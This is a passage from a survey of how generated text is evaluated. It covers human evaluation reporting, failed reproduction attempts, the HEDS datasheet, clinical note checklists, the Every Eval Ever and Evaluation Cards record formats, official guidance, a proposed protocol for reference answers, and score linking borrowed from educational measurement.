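Mei and colleagues' percentages are approximate. They measured agreement on only five papers, where their yes-or-no answers matched 81% of the time (kappa 0.51). Errors of that size could shift the percentage for a single item, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between seven items and 15.

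Human evaluation also became less common for these tasks in 2025. Based on Mei and colleagues' counts for each conference, 61% of papers on longer generated texts included it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. These shares depend on the language models' sorting, which let in some papers that didn't qualify. Yang and colleagues also found a share of 43% for 2025, although they counted a different range of tasks, including translation.

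### The ratings behind LLM judges

Yang and colleagues' data only partly support attributing the decline in human evaluation to LLM judges. After they adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to include human evaluation. The task made a bigger difference, with papers on translation and on question answering about half as likely as others to have human ratings.

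Of 433 papers that used both an LLM judge and human raters, 254 tested the judge against the people. In about three-quarters of the other 179, the judge and the people had rated at least one criterion in common, so the researchers could have compared them but didn't. Mei and colleagues found that reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human ratings to test a judge, where it matters most.

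Where researchers did compare LLM judges' scores with human ratings, agreement varied by criterion. In a sample of 70 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, the two had a moderately high correlation for overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and coherence was about 0.4 or lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are unreliable on specific criteria. Disagreement among the human raters could also explain the low correlations, since it would lower them even for an excellent judge. Criteria grouped together may also have measured different things, because Yang and colleagues sorted them into QCET's categories by name rather than by definition.

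Papers are even vaguer about what automatic metrics measure. Two annotators looked at 183 mentions of metrics in 50 papers and found that only 21% to 36% stated which quality the metric was supposed to capture. A paper might report ROUGE scores and human coherence ratings without explaining whether the two should agree.

### Trying to repeat earlier evaluations

Missing details matter most to someone who wants to repeat an evaluation. Belz, Thomson and colleagues report in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that researchers seldom try. The project behind *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* aimed to have several laboratories repeat a selection of published evaluations and find out which features of a study make its results easier to reproduce.

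The team found 177 candidate papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded 61, including those whose evaluations would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters or needed highly specialized raters such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, even the number of raters was unclear.

For each of the 116 papers, the team wrote to the authors. Authors replied for 39% of the papers, but provided enough material to continue for only 20. Some had left the university where they did the work and hadn't kept the files, and some worked for companies that wouldn't release them. After further rounds of questions, the team had all the details it needed for experiments from 15 papers (13%).

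Researchers in a reproduction project chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five while preparing them. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, later reported flaws in every experiment the project had selected. In some cases, a programming error had loaded the wrong systems' outputs, so the raters hadn't judged the texts the paper was about. No reporting rule would reveal such an error unless the researchers also released the outputs and code.

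Because of the flaws, the team decided to correct and standardize each experiment first, then run it twice and compare the two new sets of results. Repeating a faulty experiment exactly would have produced a result that meant little, though correcting it meant they were no longer repeating the same study. The comparison tests whether a sound version of the evaluation gives stable results, but it can't show whether the original paper's conclusions were right.

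These findings come from relatively cheap studies. About half of the experiments the team examined in detail used raters with special expertise, usually in linguistics or language processing. The team left out evaluations by radiologists or other physicians, which would probably be harder to repeat because fewer people could do the rating and their time costs more.

### A standard form for human evaluations

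The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form on which researchers record the details that others would need. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, describe the current version, which covers the paper and its materials, the systems, the raters and experimental design, the quality criteria, and ethics. Some of its fields would have answered the questions that the repeat studies ran into:

| Subject | What the researcher enters |
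|---|---|
| Sample size | The method and result of a power analysis, with a link to any code |
| Raters | Whether any of them were the researchers themselves, or people the researchers already knew |
| Quality criterion | The name that raters saw, and the matching name from a standard list such as QCET |
| Question | The exact words that raters saw during each judgment |
| Calculation | How individual ratings became the reported score |
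| Agreement | The method and the score, both between raters and for the same rater judging twice |

Researchers have to choose the standard name by giving the most weight to the exact question they asked and the least to the name they originally used. A study that called its criterion "coherence" but asked whether a conversation was grammatical would therefore be classified under grammaticality.

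Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment starts, as part of publicly registering the design. This could prevent some mistakes, since a researcher who has to enter the result of a power analysis may decide to do one. A form completed after the experiment only records what happened. "N/A" is an acceptable entry for statistical power, so a study with too few ratings can still have a complete form.

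The form has 62 questions for an evaluation of one criterion and 21 more for each further criterion, so a study of four criteria has 125. Belz and Thomson acknowledge that filling it in takes effort but say that the effort falls substantially with practice. Organizers and participants already use HEDS in a yearly series of repeat studies, whose fifth round is the subject of *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025). Belz and Thomson don't test whether completed forms make results more reproducible, and Mei and colleagues warn that reviewers rarely check whether authors have filled in such checklists accurately.

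HEDS also has no question about who wrote the reference answer or under what instructions, although it covers the people who rate outputs in detail. If raters compare a system's answer with an expert's, the form can show that they saw a reference but not where it came from.

Mei and colleagues suggest a much shorter remedy, a single paragraph with the essential details, and offer one about their own study as an example. That paragraph gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 for the yes-or-no questions, while the paper's main text gives 81% and 0.51. The difference doesn't affect their conclusions, but it shows how easily a summary can fail to match the data, and why it helps to publish the individual ratings as well.

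### Checklists for medical notes

Raters can disagree even when a study is well reported. In *Consultation Checklists*, Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) evaluated systems that write a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, and tried to improve agreement by giving raters a common list of facts. In an earlier study, clinicians had listened to the recording and then checked the notes for errors and omissions, but they often disagreed about what the notes should contain.

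In the new procedure, one clinician listens to the recording, lists every fact that came up, and marks each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then use the list to judge the notes, without hearing the recording. They mark each statement in the notes as correct or incorrect, and each fact on the list as present or absent. These marks give the notes' precision and recall.

Three clinicians used the checklists to rate notes for 20 real consultations. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare their agreement on the number of errors with the agreement in the earlier study.

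| What the clinicians counted | With a checklist | With only the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | 0.969 | 0.374 |
| Incorrect statements | 0.726 | 0.541 |

Savkov and colleagues say that the two studies are not directly comparable, because the consultations, sample size and number of raters differed. Their clinicians had practiced on two examples and discussed every disagreement, which may account for some of the improvement. The 0.969 is also flattering because a consultation with a long checklist will usually have many missing facts whoever counts them, so clinicians can agree on the number without agreeing on which facts are missing. When Savkov and colleagues compared the verdicts on individual facts, alpha was 0.739, which is still good.

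Agreement was lower, at 0.522, on how important each statement in the notes was, which clinicians have to judge even when they have a list of what the patient said.

A single clinician also wrote each checklist. To test how much checklists vary by writer, Savkov and colleagues had two clinicians separately write them for the same ten practice consultations. The second clinician's lists contained 93.7% of the first's facts, but the first's contained only 78.3% of the second's, apparently because the second went into more detail. A system's recall could therefore depend on which clinician wrote the list. After hearing the recordings, the raters changed an average of 3.9% of their verdicts on whether a statement was correct. Most of the statements whose verdicts changed were true but missing from the checklist.

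The checklists also seemed to make better references for automatic metrics than a doctor's own notes. With the checklists as references, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the clinicians' ratings rose from 0.43 to 0.64, and BERTScore's from 0.38 to 0.58. But the clinicians had used the same checklists to produce those ratings, which gave the checklists an advantage. A fairer test would compare metric scores from both kinds of reference with ratings from clinicians who had only heard the recording.

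The procedure is slow. A checklist for a ten-minute consultation has about 56 items and takes around an hour to write, although researchers can reuse it for every system. A rater then needs about five minutes to read the checklist and 15 minutes for each set of notes, so judging five sets takes about 80 minutes in total. In the earlier study, a rater could listen to a consultation and judge five sets of notes in an hour.

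### When tasks need different criteria

Standard criteria could make some evaluations worse, because tasks differ. Translation raters who use MQM or ESA look for mistranslations, which don't exist in a story written from scratch. Mei and colleagues accept that different aims should lead to different evaluations, but they ask researchers to consider whether to adopt the criteria and scales of earlier studies, and to explain any new choice. Only a quarter of the papers they read used earlier work to justify their choice of qualities to rate.

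Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, provide some evidence for the objection. Instead of choosing criteria in advance, they had German speakers rate 45 translations and 40 summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "simple" and "complicated". They then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups adjectives with similar patterns of ratings. Each task produced four groups:

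| Translations | Summaries |
|---|---|
| Precision | Linguistic logic |
| Complexity | Complexity |
| Grammaticality | Clarity |
| Transparency | Predictability |

Only complexity appears in both columns, but the columns overstate how differently readers judge the two kinds of text. Some of the difference exists because the researchers gave the two groups of participants partly different adjectives. The labels add to it. "Precise" and "complete" belong to the largest group in both tasks, but the researchers called that group "precision" for translations and "linguistic logic" for summaries. "Unambiguous" belongs to precision in one task and is the only adjective under clarity in the other. Pham and colleagues publish the adjectives with the labels, so a reader can see how much the two sets of criteria overlap.

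## Shared formats for publishing evaluation results

Researchers who use HEDS have to enter the details of their human evaluations themselves. Two linked projects from June 2026 instead convert scores that are already public, whether people or software produced them, to a common format that programs can search and compare.

### One record per evaluation run

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a standard record for an evaluation run, and each record can hold several scores for one model. The paper gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta. Its published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, include both 63.7 and 48.8 because evaluators used different software. If scores can differ this much on a test with fixed answers, readers need even more detail to interpret scores for free text.

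The record has five blocks:

| Block | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the score comes from a run or a document |
| Model | The model's name, and the service or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Settings for generating outputs, such as the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and the maximum length |
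| Results | Each score and its metric, with the possible range, whether lower is better, and any measure of uncertainty |
| Individual items | An optional second file with each prompt, reference, output and score |

This is a shortened record for an invented summarization result:

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "news-summaries/example-lab_writer-1/1780000000",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780000000",
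  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example University",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "lm_eval", "version": "unknown"},
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Writer 1",
    "id": "example-lab/writer-1",
    "inference_platform": "unknown"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "News summaries",
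    "source_data": {
      "dataset_name": "News summaries",
      "source_type": "other"
    },
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "ROUGE-L",
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.28},
    "generation_config": {
      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 200}
    }
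  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "writer-1_samples.jsonl"
  }
}
```

The last entry points to the file of individual items, which would have one line per article. An evaluator could also add metric settings, such as whether ROUGE used stemming. SacreBLEU prints settings like these automatically, but here the evaluator has to choose to include them.

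By May 2026, the project's database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. These results had come in 31 formats, and about 71% were from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. None of the 25 most common benchmarks evaluates summaries, translations or reports, so the database is more useful for studying how researchers report scores in general than for studying the tasks in earlier sections.

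Batzner and colleagues show how the extra details can explain a difference between scores. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text (lower is better). For example, one program reported a perplexity of 5.47 for the model Llama 2 7B, and another reported 8.79 on the same text. The total prediction error was identical, but one program averaged it over tokens (words or parts of words) and the other over whole words. A record that names the program and the type of average shows that the two numbers aren't comparable.

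The files of individual items reveal other problems that average scores alone wouldn't show. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a widely used evaluation package, and compared each item's score with the official one. On one test, the two runs had no items in common, because a change in the order of the data had led the software to select different examples. On another, the official outputs of the Pythia model were empty and had scored zero, while the new outputs contained text and scored slightly higher.

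### Adding a description of the benchmark

A record of a run contains little about the benchmark itself. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines Every Eval Ever's records with benchmark cards, which describe a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring method and limitations. An existing program, Auto-BenchmarkCards, writes these cards by gathering material from the benchmark's paper and online pages and having a language model organize it. The program then checks each card's statements against the sources.

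Evaluation Cards also replaces the usual combination of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that reports several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the test | Advanced math |
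| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" would leave out most of this path. If someone else reported a different score on another part of the same family, the two results would seem to conflict.

Each card then has four signals, meant to help readers decide how far to trust a score:

| Signal | How Evaluation Cards calculates it |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or maximum length is missing. Tests of AI agents need three more fields. |
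| Completeness | Gives the average share filled in across 28 fields about the benchmark and its results |
| Provenance | Shows whether the developer or another party reported the score, and whether several parties did |
| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

The comparability rule flags a group of scores if

(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

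For LLaMA 65B, this gives (63.7 − 48.8) / 100 = 0.149, almost three times the threshold. The rule applies whether the results come from one party using different setups or from different parties.

### The audit of public results

Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results. (The total is 101,843 in their abstract and 101,955 in the main text.) They grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric, and 96.5% of the 50,461 groups lacked at least one of the basic settings. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The developers' results included none of these settings, while the outside parties' results included 16.6% of them on average.

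These figures may make researchers' reporting look worse than it is. A program that copies a table of scores from a paper can miss a temperature reported in the methods section. Missing fields are still a problem for people who use the database, but they don't prove that the original papers left out the settings.

The median benchmark scored 10.7% for completeness, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This low score mainly reflects the limited coverage of Auto-BenchmarkCards. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card, so the median benchmark had none. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark without a card could still have a thorough paper.

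Of the 49,865 pairs of models and benchmarks, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers can seldom check a score against someone else's. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). Scores diverged in only 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party, but that count probably includes many pairs for which the parties had no metric in common. If so, 51.9% is the more useful figure, although it comes from a small sample.

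Some of the disagreements could be matching errors. The software has to recognize when two names refer to the same thing, and in samples of 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. It will report a false conflict if it merges two different benchmarks, and it will miss cases in which several parties reported the same result if it treats one benchmark as two.

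### Whether the formats record the references

Neither project set out to solve the problem of differing references, but both have fields that could help. This is how the published field lists cover five details that affected scores in earlier sections:

| Detail | Every Eval Ever's record | Benchmark card |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the references | No field | Could go in a text field about annotation |
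| Guidelines for the writers | No field | Could go in the same text field |
| Number of references per item | Possible to count if the optional file is available | No separate field |
| What counted as a match | Metric name, with optional settings and description | Text field about how the score is calculated |
| LLM judge | Optional field for the judge model and its prompt | No separate field |

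The card's annotation field is supposed to cover the method, quality control, agreement between annotators and the role people played. A good entry could say that five radiologists wrote the references under attached guidelines. But an entry that said only "experts annotated the data" would also count as filled in. The program that checks the cards tests whether statements are true but doesn't test for important omissions.

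A benchmark card also can't describe references that one study changed, such as the radiology reports that Jeong and colleagues rewrote. Scores against every version could carry the same benchmark name, but the card would describe only the original references. ROUGE scores against different people's summaries would also have the same address in the five-level path, unless the evaluator entered each set of references as a separate split.

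The optional file of individual items is the most useful part of Every Eval Ever for this problem, because it can contain the references themselves. It can also identify each item by a hash, a short code calculated from the prompt and the reference. If someone replaces the reference for a news article, the hash changes, which would reveal the replacement even if nobody had mentioned it. But a program that matched items only by hash would treat the article as a new item and wouldn't compare the two scores.

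The file was designed for questions that have a correct answer, and it fits free text less well. When the project's software converts HELM results, it looks for an exact-match score for each item and, if there is none, compares the output with the reference. Good summaries hardly ever match their references word for word, so if the software treats summaries this way, the file could mark nearly all of them as wrong even though the average ROUGE score in the main record is right.

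The record has a place for the judge's settings, but they may be missing from it. Software that converts logs from Inspect, an evaluation package from the UK's AI Security Institute, copies the judge's name and prompt when the log includes them. The descriptions of the converters for HELM and the other main package, lm-eval-harness, don't mention the judge. Reuel and colleagues say the detailed view of an Evaluation Card shows the judge's settings, but their list of imported fields doesn't include them. There is also no separate field for the judge's version, so a reader would know it only if the model's name included it.

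The signals can also miss problems with references. The invented summarization record above includes a temperature and a maximum length, so Evaluation Cards wouldn't flag it as hard to reproduce. But without the references, nobody could recalculate its ROUGE score. The 5% threshold is also too coarse for many comparisons of summaries. On ROUGE's usual scale of 0 to 100, it allows a difference of 5 points. That is larger than both the effect of stemming in *CiteBench* and the gap between the best and worst language models on SummEval in *References Matter*. Either difference could change a ranking without triggering the flag.

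If two scores differed by more than 5% because they were computed against different references, the card would list the recorded settings that differed. It might list none, or it might list a small temperature difference unrelated to the gap.

### Reporting rules in medicine

Medical researchers have a checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, that covers the development and evaluation of language models, according to *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*. Authors can fill it in for their own paper and list the section that addresses each item. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* does this.

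The checklist leaves the details in the paper's prose, where authors have room to explain how they arrived at the correct answers. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, which follows TRIPOD-LLM, treats building its reference standard (the judgments it counts as correct) as a separate stage of the study. However, a program can't search such explanations across thousands of papers as easily as it can search Every Eval Ever's records.

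Medical papers often omit the same kinds of details. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to assess 23 studies about kidney medicine. Most described their background and aims adequately, but many gave incomplete information about their data or did not report how they had prompted the model, and few shared code. The reviewers applied the checklist to finished studies, so their results show a need for better reporting but not whether TRIPOD-LLM improves it.

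Older medical checklists for AI don't fully solve the problem. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* points out that they weren't written to handle a language model that can give different outputs for the same input. A study that reports one output per question may therefore be hard to repeat even if its references are well documented.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have also started to publish advice on evaluations. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft recommends that evaluators document what each benchmark measures and report the uncertainty in their scores. According to the draft, automated benchmarks work best for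 structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less well for subjective tasks. Summaries and research reports are often closer to subjective tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, built on this draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that evaluators may adjust the prompt for each model if they want to find out what it can do at its best, but should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders for all the models they compare.

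That rule would prevent several of the problems in earlier sections, including the mixing of scores from different judges. The guidance also recommends:

- checking an LLM judge against people's judgments on a representative sample
- keeping logs of the judge's work as well as the model's
- numbering each version of an evaluation, with a new main number for any major change in its design
- recording every change to a rubric, the reason for it and its effect on the results

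Version numbers would be especially useful for reference answers. If a team replaced half of them, it could label the new test version 2.0, and readers would know not to combine its scores with those from version 1.0. Every Eval Ever records the versions of its own format and of the evaluation software, but it has no separate field for the benchmark's version.

The guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests and doesn't cover how to build new ones, so it has no advice on who should write the references or what instructions the writers should have. It also suggests keeping questions or answers private so that models can't learn them in training. This conflicts with full disclosure, because a complete file in Every Eval Ever's format would publish both. Developers who keep a benchmark's references secret could still describe the writers, their guidelines and the number of references per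 item, which would give away little about the answers.

### The adoption problem

A format helps only if people use it. Reuel and colleagues say that earlier manual documentation forms have not been widely used, partly because they make evaluators repeat information they have already put in other documents.

Both projects respond by asking for as little manual work as possible. Every Eval Ever has converters for three common evaluation packages and many public leaderboards. It accepts incomplete records, since a strict standard would exclude most existing results. Evaluation Cards shows readers which fields are missing but doesn't grade or reject results. Batzner and colleagues also offer co-authorship to major contributors.

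This approach has worked well for collecting scores but much less well for collecting details. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often fields were filled in, giving each of the 31 formats equal weight:

| Field | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples, for estimating uncertainty | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
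| Maximum length | 23% |

A converter can copy a temperature from a log, but it can't determine who wrote the references if neither the log nor the paper includes that information. The criteria Batzner and colleagues used to choose their fields may add to this gap. Each field had to appear already in at least one evaluation package or published result, most contributors had to consider it necessary, and others had to be likely to be able to report it. These criteria are sensible for a format that has to work with existing data, but they favor details that software already records.

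Evaluation Cards has two fields that depend on evaluators volunteering information: a link to a plan registered before the study, and whether a model or benchmark is still maintained. The audit found neither field filled in for any benchmark. The project was new, so this isn't a fair test of whether people will use the fields, but it does suggest that an optional field describing the reference writers wouldn't be enough to get that information reported.

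More complete records could also create a false impression of quality. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of a good evaluation, although the score measures only documentation. The card for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has 26 of its 28 fields filled in, but 98% of the 5,079 results reported for the benchmark lack at least one basic setting.

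## What the cases have in common, and what a shared protocol would have to fix

In each of the five tasks, researchers kept the outputs the same, changed the references or the scoring rules, and compared the scores. The table shows a central result for each task, taken from *References Matter* for summaries, Jeong and colleagues for X-ray reports, Kim and colleagues for translation, Upadhyay and colleagues for research reports, and Dixit and Hosseini for medical answers.

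| Task | What varied | How far scores moved | Did the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whose summary was the reference | Human summaries of one article scored about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart | Yes. Two ROUGE-L rankings typically disagreed on 36 of 190 pairs of systems |
| X-ray reports | The style of the reference | One report's GREEN score fell from 0.833 to 0 | Yes. CheXOne rose from third to first |
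| Translation | Errors in the reference | Wrong names raised chrF by 43 points | Wrong names reversed up to 8 of 36 pairs, but most kinds of error at most 2 |
| Research reports | Who chose and matched the nuggets | One system's score ranged from 0.37 to 0.53 | Two leading systems switched places twice |
| Medical answers | Whether criteria with several parts were split | Up to 15.9 points in the affected conversations | No, for six systems under two judges |

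The rows use different metrics and different numbers of systems, so they can't show which task has the worst problem.

### Why some changes reorder systems

Changing the wording or style of the references reordered systems in summarization and radiology. Splitting bundled medical criteria changed the scores but not the order of the systems. Whether the ranking changes depends on how evenly a change affects the systems. If A leads B by 2 points, B overtakes A only when the change helps B by more than 2 points relative to A. A change that lowers every score by 10 points makes two papers' scores incomparable if only one of them adopts it, but it does not change the ranking.

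Splitting the criteria came close to that. With Qwen3.8 27B as the judge, the six systems' scores on HealthBench Professional fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, so the gap between any two systems changed by at most 1.2 points. Only two pairs of adjacent systems in the ranking were less than 1.2 points apart, and in both pairs the two scores fell by nearly the same amount. By contrast, one rewrite of the X-ray references improved MedVersa's RadCliQ score by 0.07 and worsened MedGemma-4B's by 0.13, because MedVersa already used the term that the rewrite introduced.

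The way criteria are written can affect rankings, just as references can. Suppose a criterion asks for at least one of three suitable drugs. If researchers split it into one criterion per drug, a system that always names all three loses nothing, while a system that names only one loses two-thirds of the points. The six medical systems apparently didn't differ much in how many options they named, since splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered all their scores by 4.0 to 4.5 points under the Qwen judge. With more varied systems, or systems with closer scores, splitting the criteria might well have changed the order.

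Researchers usually can't predict whether a choice will favor the way some systems answer. A protocol therefore has to require them both to disclose their choices and to test how much their results depend on the references.

### A protocol in three parts

A workable protocol would set some rules for every task, require every study to report certain facts, and leave other decisions to people who know the task.

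| | Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for all tasks | Version numbers for references and criteria | Readers compare scores from before and after an edit |
| | One requirement per criterion | Partly correct answers get full credit or none |
| | Published rules for matching and adding up points | The same verdicts produce different scores |
| | A named version of the judge, with its prompt and settings | A stricter judge makes a system look worse |
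| Reported by all studies | Who wrote the references, and under what guidelines | Readers can't tell what the references represent |
| | Agreement between writers and between raters | Readers can't tell how far experts differ |
| | Scores on each set of references | One writer's habits decide the ranking |
| | All outputs and individual verdicts | Nobody can rescore the systems |
| Left to each task | Required content, style and weights | Uniform rules reward the wrong things |

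No existing form covers all of this, and neither the Human Evaluation Datasheet nor Every Eval Ever's record asks who wrote the references.

The rule about single requirements takes some care to apply. Aich and colleagues give the example of a criterion that awards 10 points if a summary is "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". A judge who finds the summary accurate but dull can't tell how many points to give it. In their better example, a short answer earns 2 points for answering the question, 1 point for each of two supporting reasons and 1 point for staying within 150 words.

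A criterion that accepts any one of three equally good drugs is a single requirement and should stay whole. Criteria writers could ask whether an answer that meets one part of a criterion would be better if it also met another. If it would, they should split the criterion.

The matching rules have to define what the judge should accept. Aich and colleagues call a criterion "ungrounded" if the judge has to verify something without being given an answer key, acceptable variants, a tolerance or a rule for deciding. The criterion "gives the correct dose" should therefore include the dose and the acceptable range. The scoring rules also have to cover partial matches, negative totals and questions with several reference answers.

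The choice of reference can reverse a ranking. In *One Reference or Many?*, Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026) scored machine-written peer reviews of research papers against the original human reviews, averaging the results, and then against a single review that a language model had merged from them. Against the original reviews, a Llama model with no special training had a ROUGE-1 score of 41.2, and AutoRev, a system trained on merged reviews, had 40.2. Against the merged reviews, AutoRev led by 54.3 to 45.0. Merged reviews are longer than the originals, and AutoRev's lead came from higher recall.

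Naming the judge matters even when judges mostly agree. In Dixit and Hosseini's data, pairs of judges had a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88 on whether an answer met a criterion, yet two systems still swapped ranks when the judge changed.

The guidelines given to reference writers can affect how similar their references are. The human summaries in GUMSum resembled one another more than those in SummEval or DUC2004, and *References Matter* suggests that GUMSum's stricter guidelines are the reason. A reader who can't see the guidelines can't tell whether references are similar because the writers agreed about the text or because they followed detailed instructions.

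For translation, Kim and colleagues also recommend reporting a reference-free score next to the reference-based one, which takes little extra work. Large disagreements between the two can reveal untranslated passages in a reference, or a reference that belongs to a different sentence. In their tests with XCOMET, however, this method detected wrong names no better than chance.

The number of references should depend on the task. Chitale and colleagues measured how much the references for one input differ in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they are identical and 1 means they differ as much as randomly chosen texts from the same task. Translation scored 0.15, peer reviews 0.61 and dialogue 0.92. A few references may represent the good translations of a sentence fairly well, but no practical number could represent the good replies in a conversation. The measure ignores most differences in wording,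 so a metric such as BLEU, which compares wording, may need more references for translation than the score of 0.15 suggests.

### One report of results

Suppose a team tests two summarization systems, A and B, on 200 news articles. Five journalists each summarize all 200 articles under the same guidelines, which gives the team five complete sets of references. It scores the same outputs against each set:

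| Reference set | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 2 | 58 | 61 | −3 |
| 3 | 65 | 57 | 8 |
| 4 | 55 | 59 | −4 |
| 5 | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Average | 60 | 59 | 1 |

A leads on average and in three of the five sets. To judge whether that lead could be luck, the team looks at how much it varies. The five leads differ from their average of 1 by 1, −4, 7, −5 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 92, so

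standard deviation = √(92 / 4) = 4.8

standard error = 4.8 / √5 = 2.1

The lead is less than half its standard error. With only five sets, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about −5 to 7. The team hasn't shown that the systems differ or that they are equally good, because the interval includes zero as well as sizable leads for either system.

If the team had hired only the third journalist, it would have reported that A was 8 points ahead. With only the fourth, it would have reported that B was 4 points ahead. Both results would have been correct for the reference used, but readers could not have told from either one that a different reference would reverse the ranking.

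Adding journalists would reduce the standard error only slowly. If the leads kept varying this much, the team would need about 92 sets to bring it down to half a point. The team would probably gain more by spending the money on a better metric or some human ratings.

The individual scores are also useful. A's scores range from 55 to 65 and B's from 57 to 61, so A's depend more on who wrote the references. A newspaper with a strong house style might learn more from the score against the reference set closest to that style than from the average.

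This calculation covers only the choice of writer. All five sets use the same 200 articles, so the team also needs an interval that shows how the lead might change with other articles. The standard error also assumes that the five journalists worked independently. Five rewrites of one journalist's summaries would show the effect of style, but not the effect of different opinions about what belongs in a summary.

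### Linking two studies with the same outputs

Two studies could both follow the protocol and still use different references and criteria. Test developers have a similar problem when students take different versions of an exam. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026) builds on earlier handbook chapters about that problem, which go back to 1951.

*Module 6 Linking and Equating I CTT Methods* (2025), a teaching text, describes a 40-question test whose average score rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, but with different questions. The new questions may be easier, the new students may be better, or both. Similarly, when one paper reports 55 for its system and another reports 65 for a different system against different references, the gap may come from the systems, the references, or both.

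Test developers separate the two explanations with anchors, which are questions or test takers that both versions share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses language models as the shared test takers. This works especially well because every model can be given every question, which is rarely practical with students.

For free text, a fixed collection of outputs could be the anchor. Suppose two studies use the same articles but have different references, criteria and judges. Each study scores the same archived outputs from 20 systems. If the systems' scores have an average of m₁ and a standard deviation of s₁ in the first study, and m₂ and s₂ in the second, then a score of x in the first study corresponds to

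y = m₂ + (s₂ / s₁) × (x − m₁)

in the second. Say the archived systems average 55 in the first study, with a standard deviation of 10, and 45 in the second, with a standard deviation of 8. A new system that scores 65 in the first study is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 45 + 0.8 × 10 = 53 in the second. A rival that scored 56 in the second study therefore seems to be 3 points ahead, although its published score is 9 points lower.

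If the studies use different articles, one team has to write references for some of the other's articles before it can score the anchors. Shared criteria can also link the studies. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) treats documents as test takers and rubric criteria as test questions, and uses criteria that several search queries share to put the documents' scores on one scale.

### When linking fails

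In educational measurement, "equating" has a narrow meaning. The National Academies, which advise the US government, reserve the term for versions of a single test that have the same specifications, about the same difficulty and reliability, and the same purpose. *equate Package Vignette*, the guide to a statistics program, uses "linking" for tests that don't meet those conditions, and describes the linked scores as similar but not interchangeable. Most score conversions between studies of generated text would count as linking.

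*Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) warns that no equating procedure works adequately when tests differ markedly in content, difficulty or reliability. The warning also applies to methods based on item response theory, the kind of statistical model that *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* uses. A score for including facts and a score for including facts with correct citations measure different abilities, so a formula that converts one to the other will be wrong for systems that are good at only one of them.

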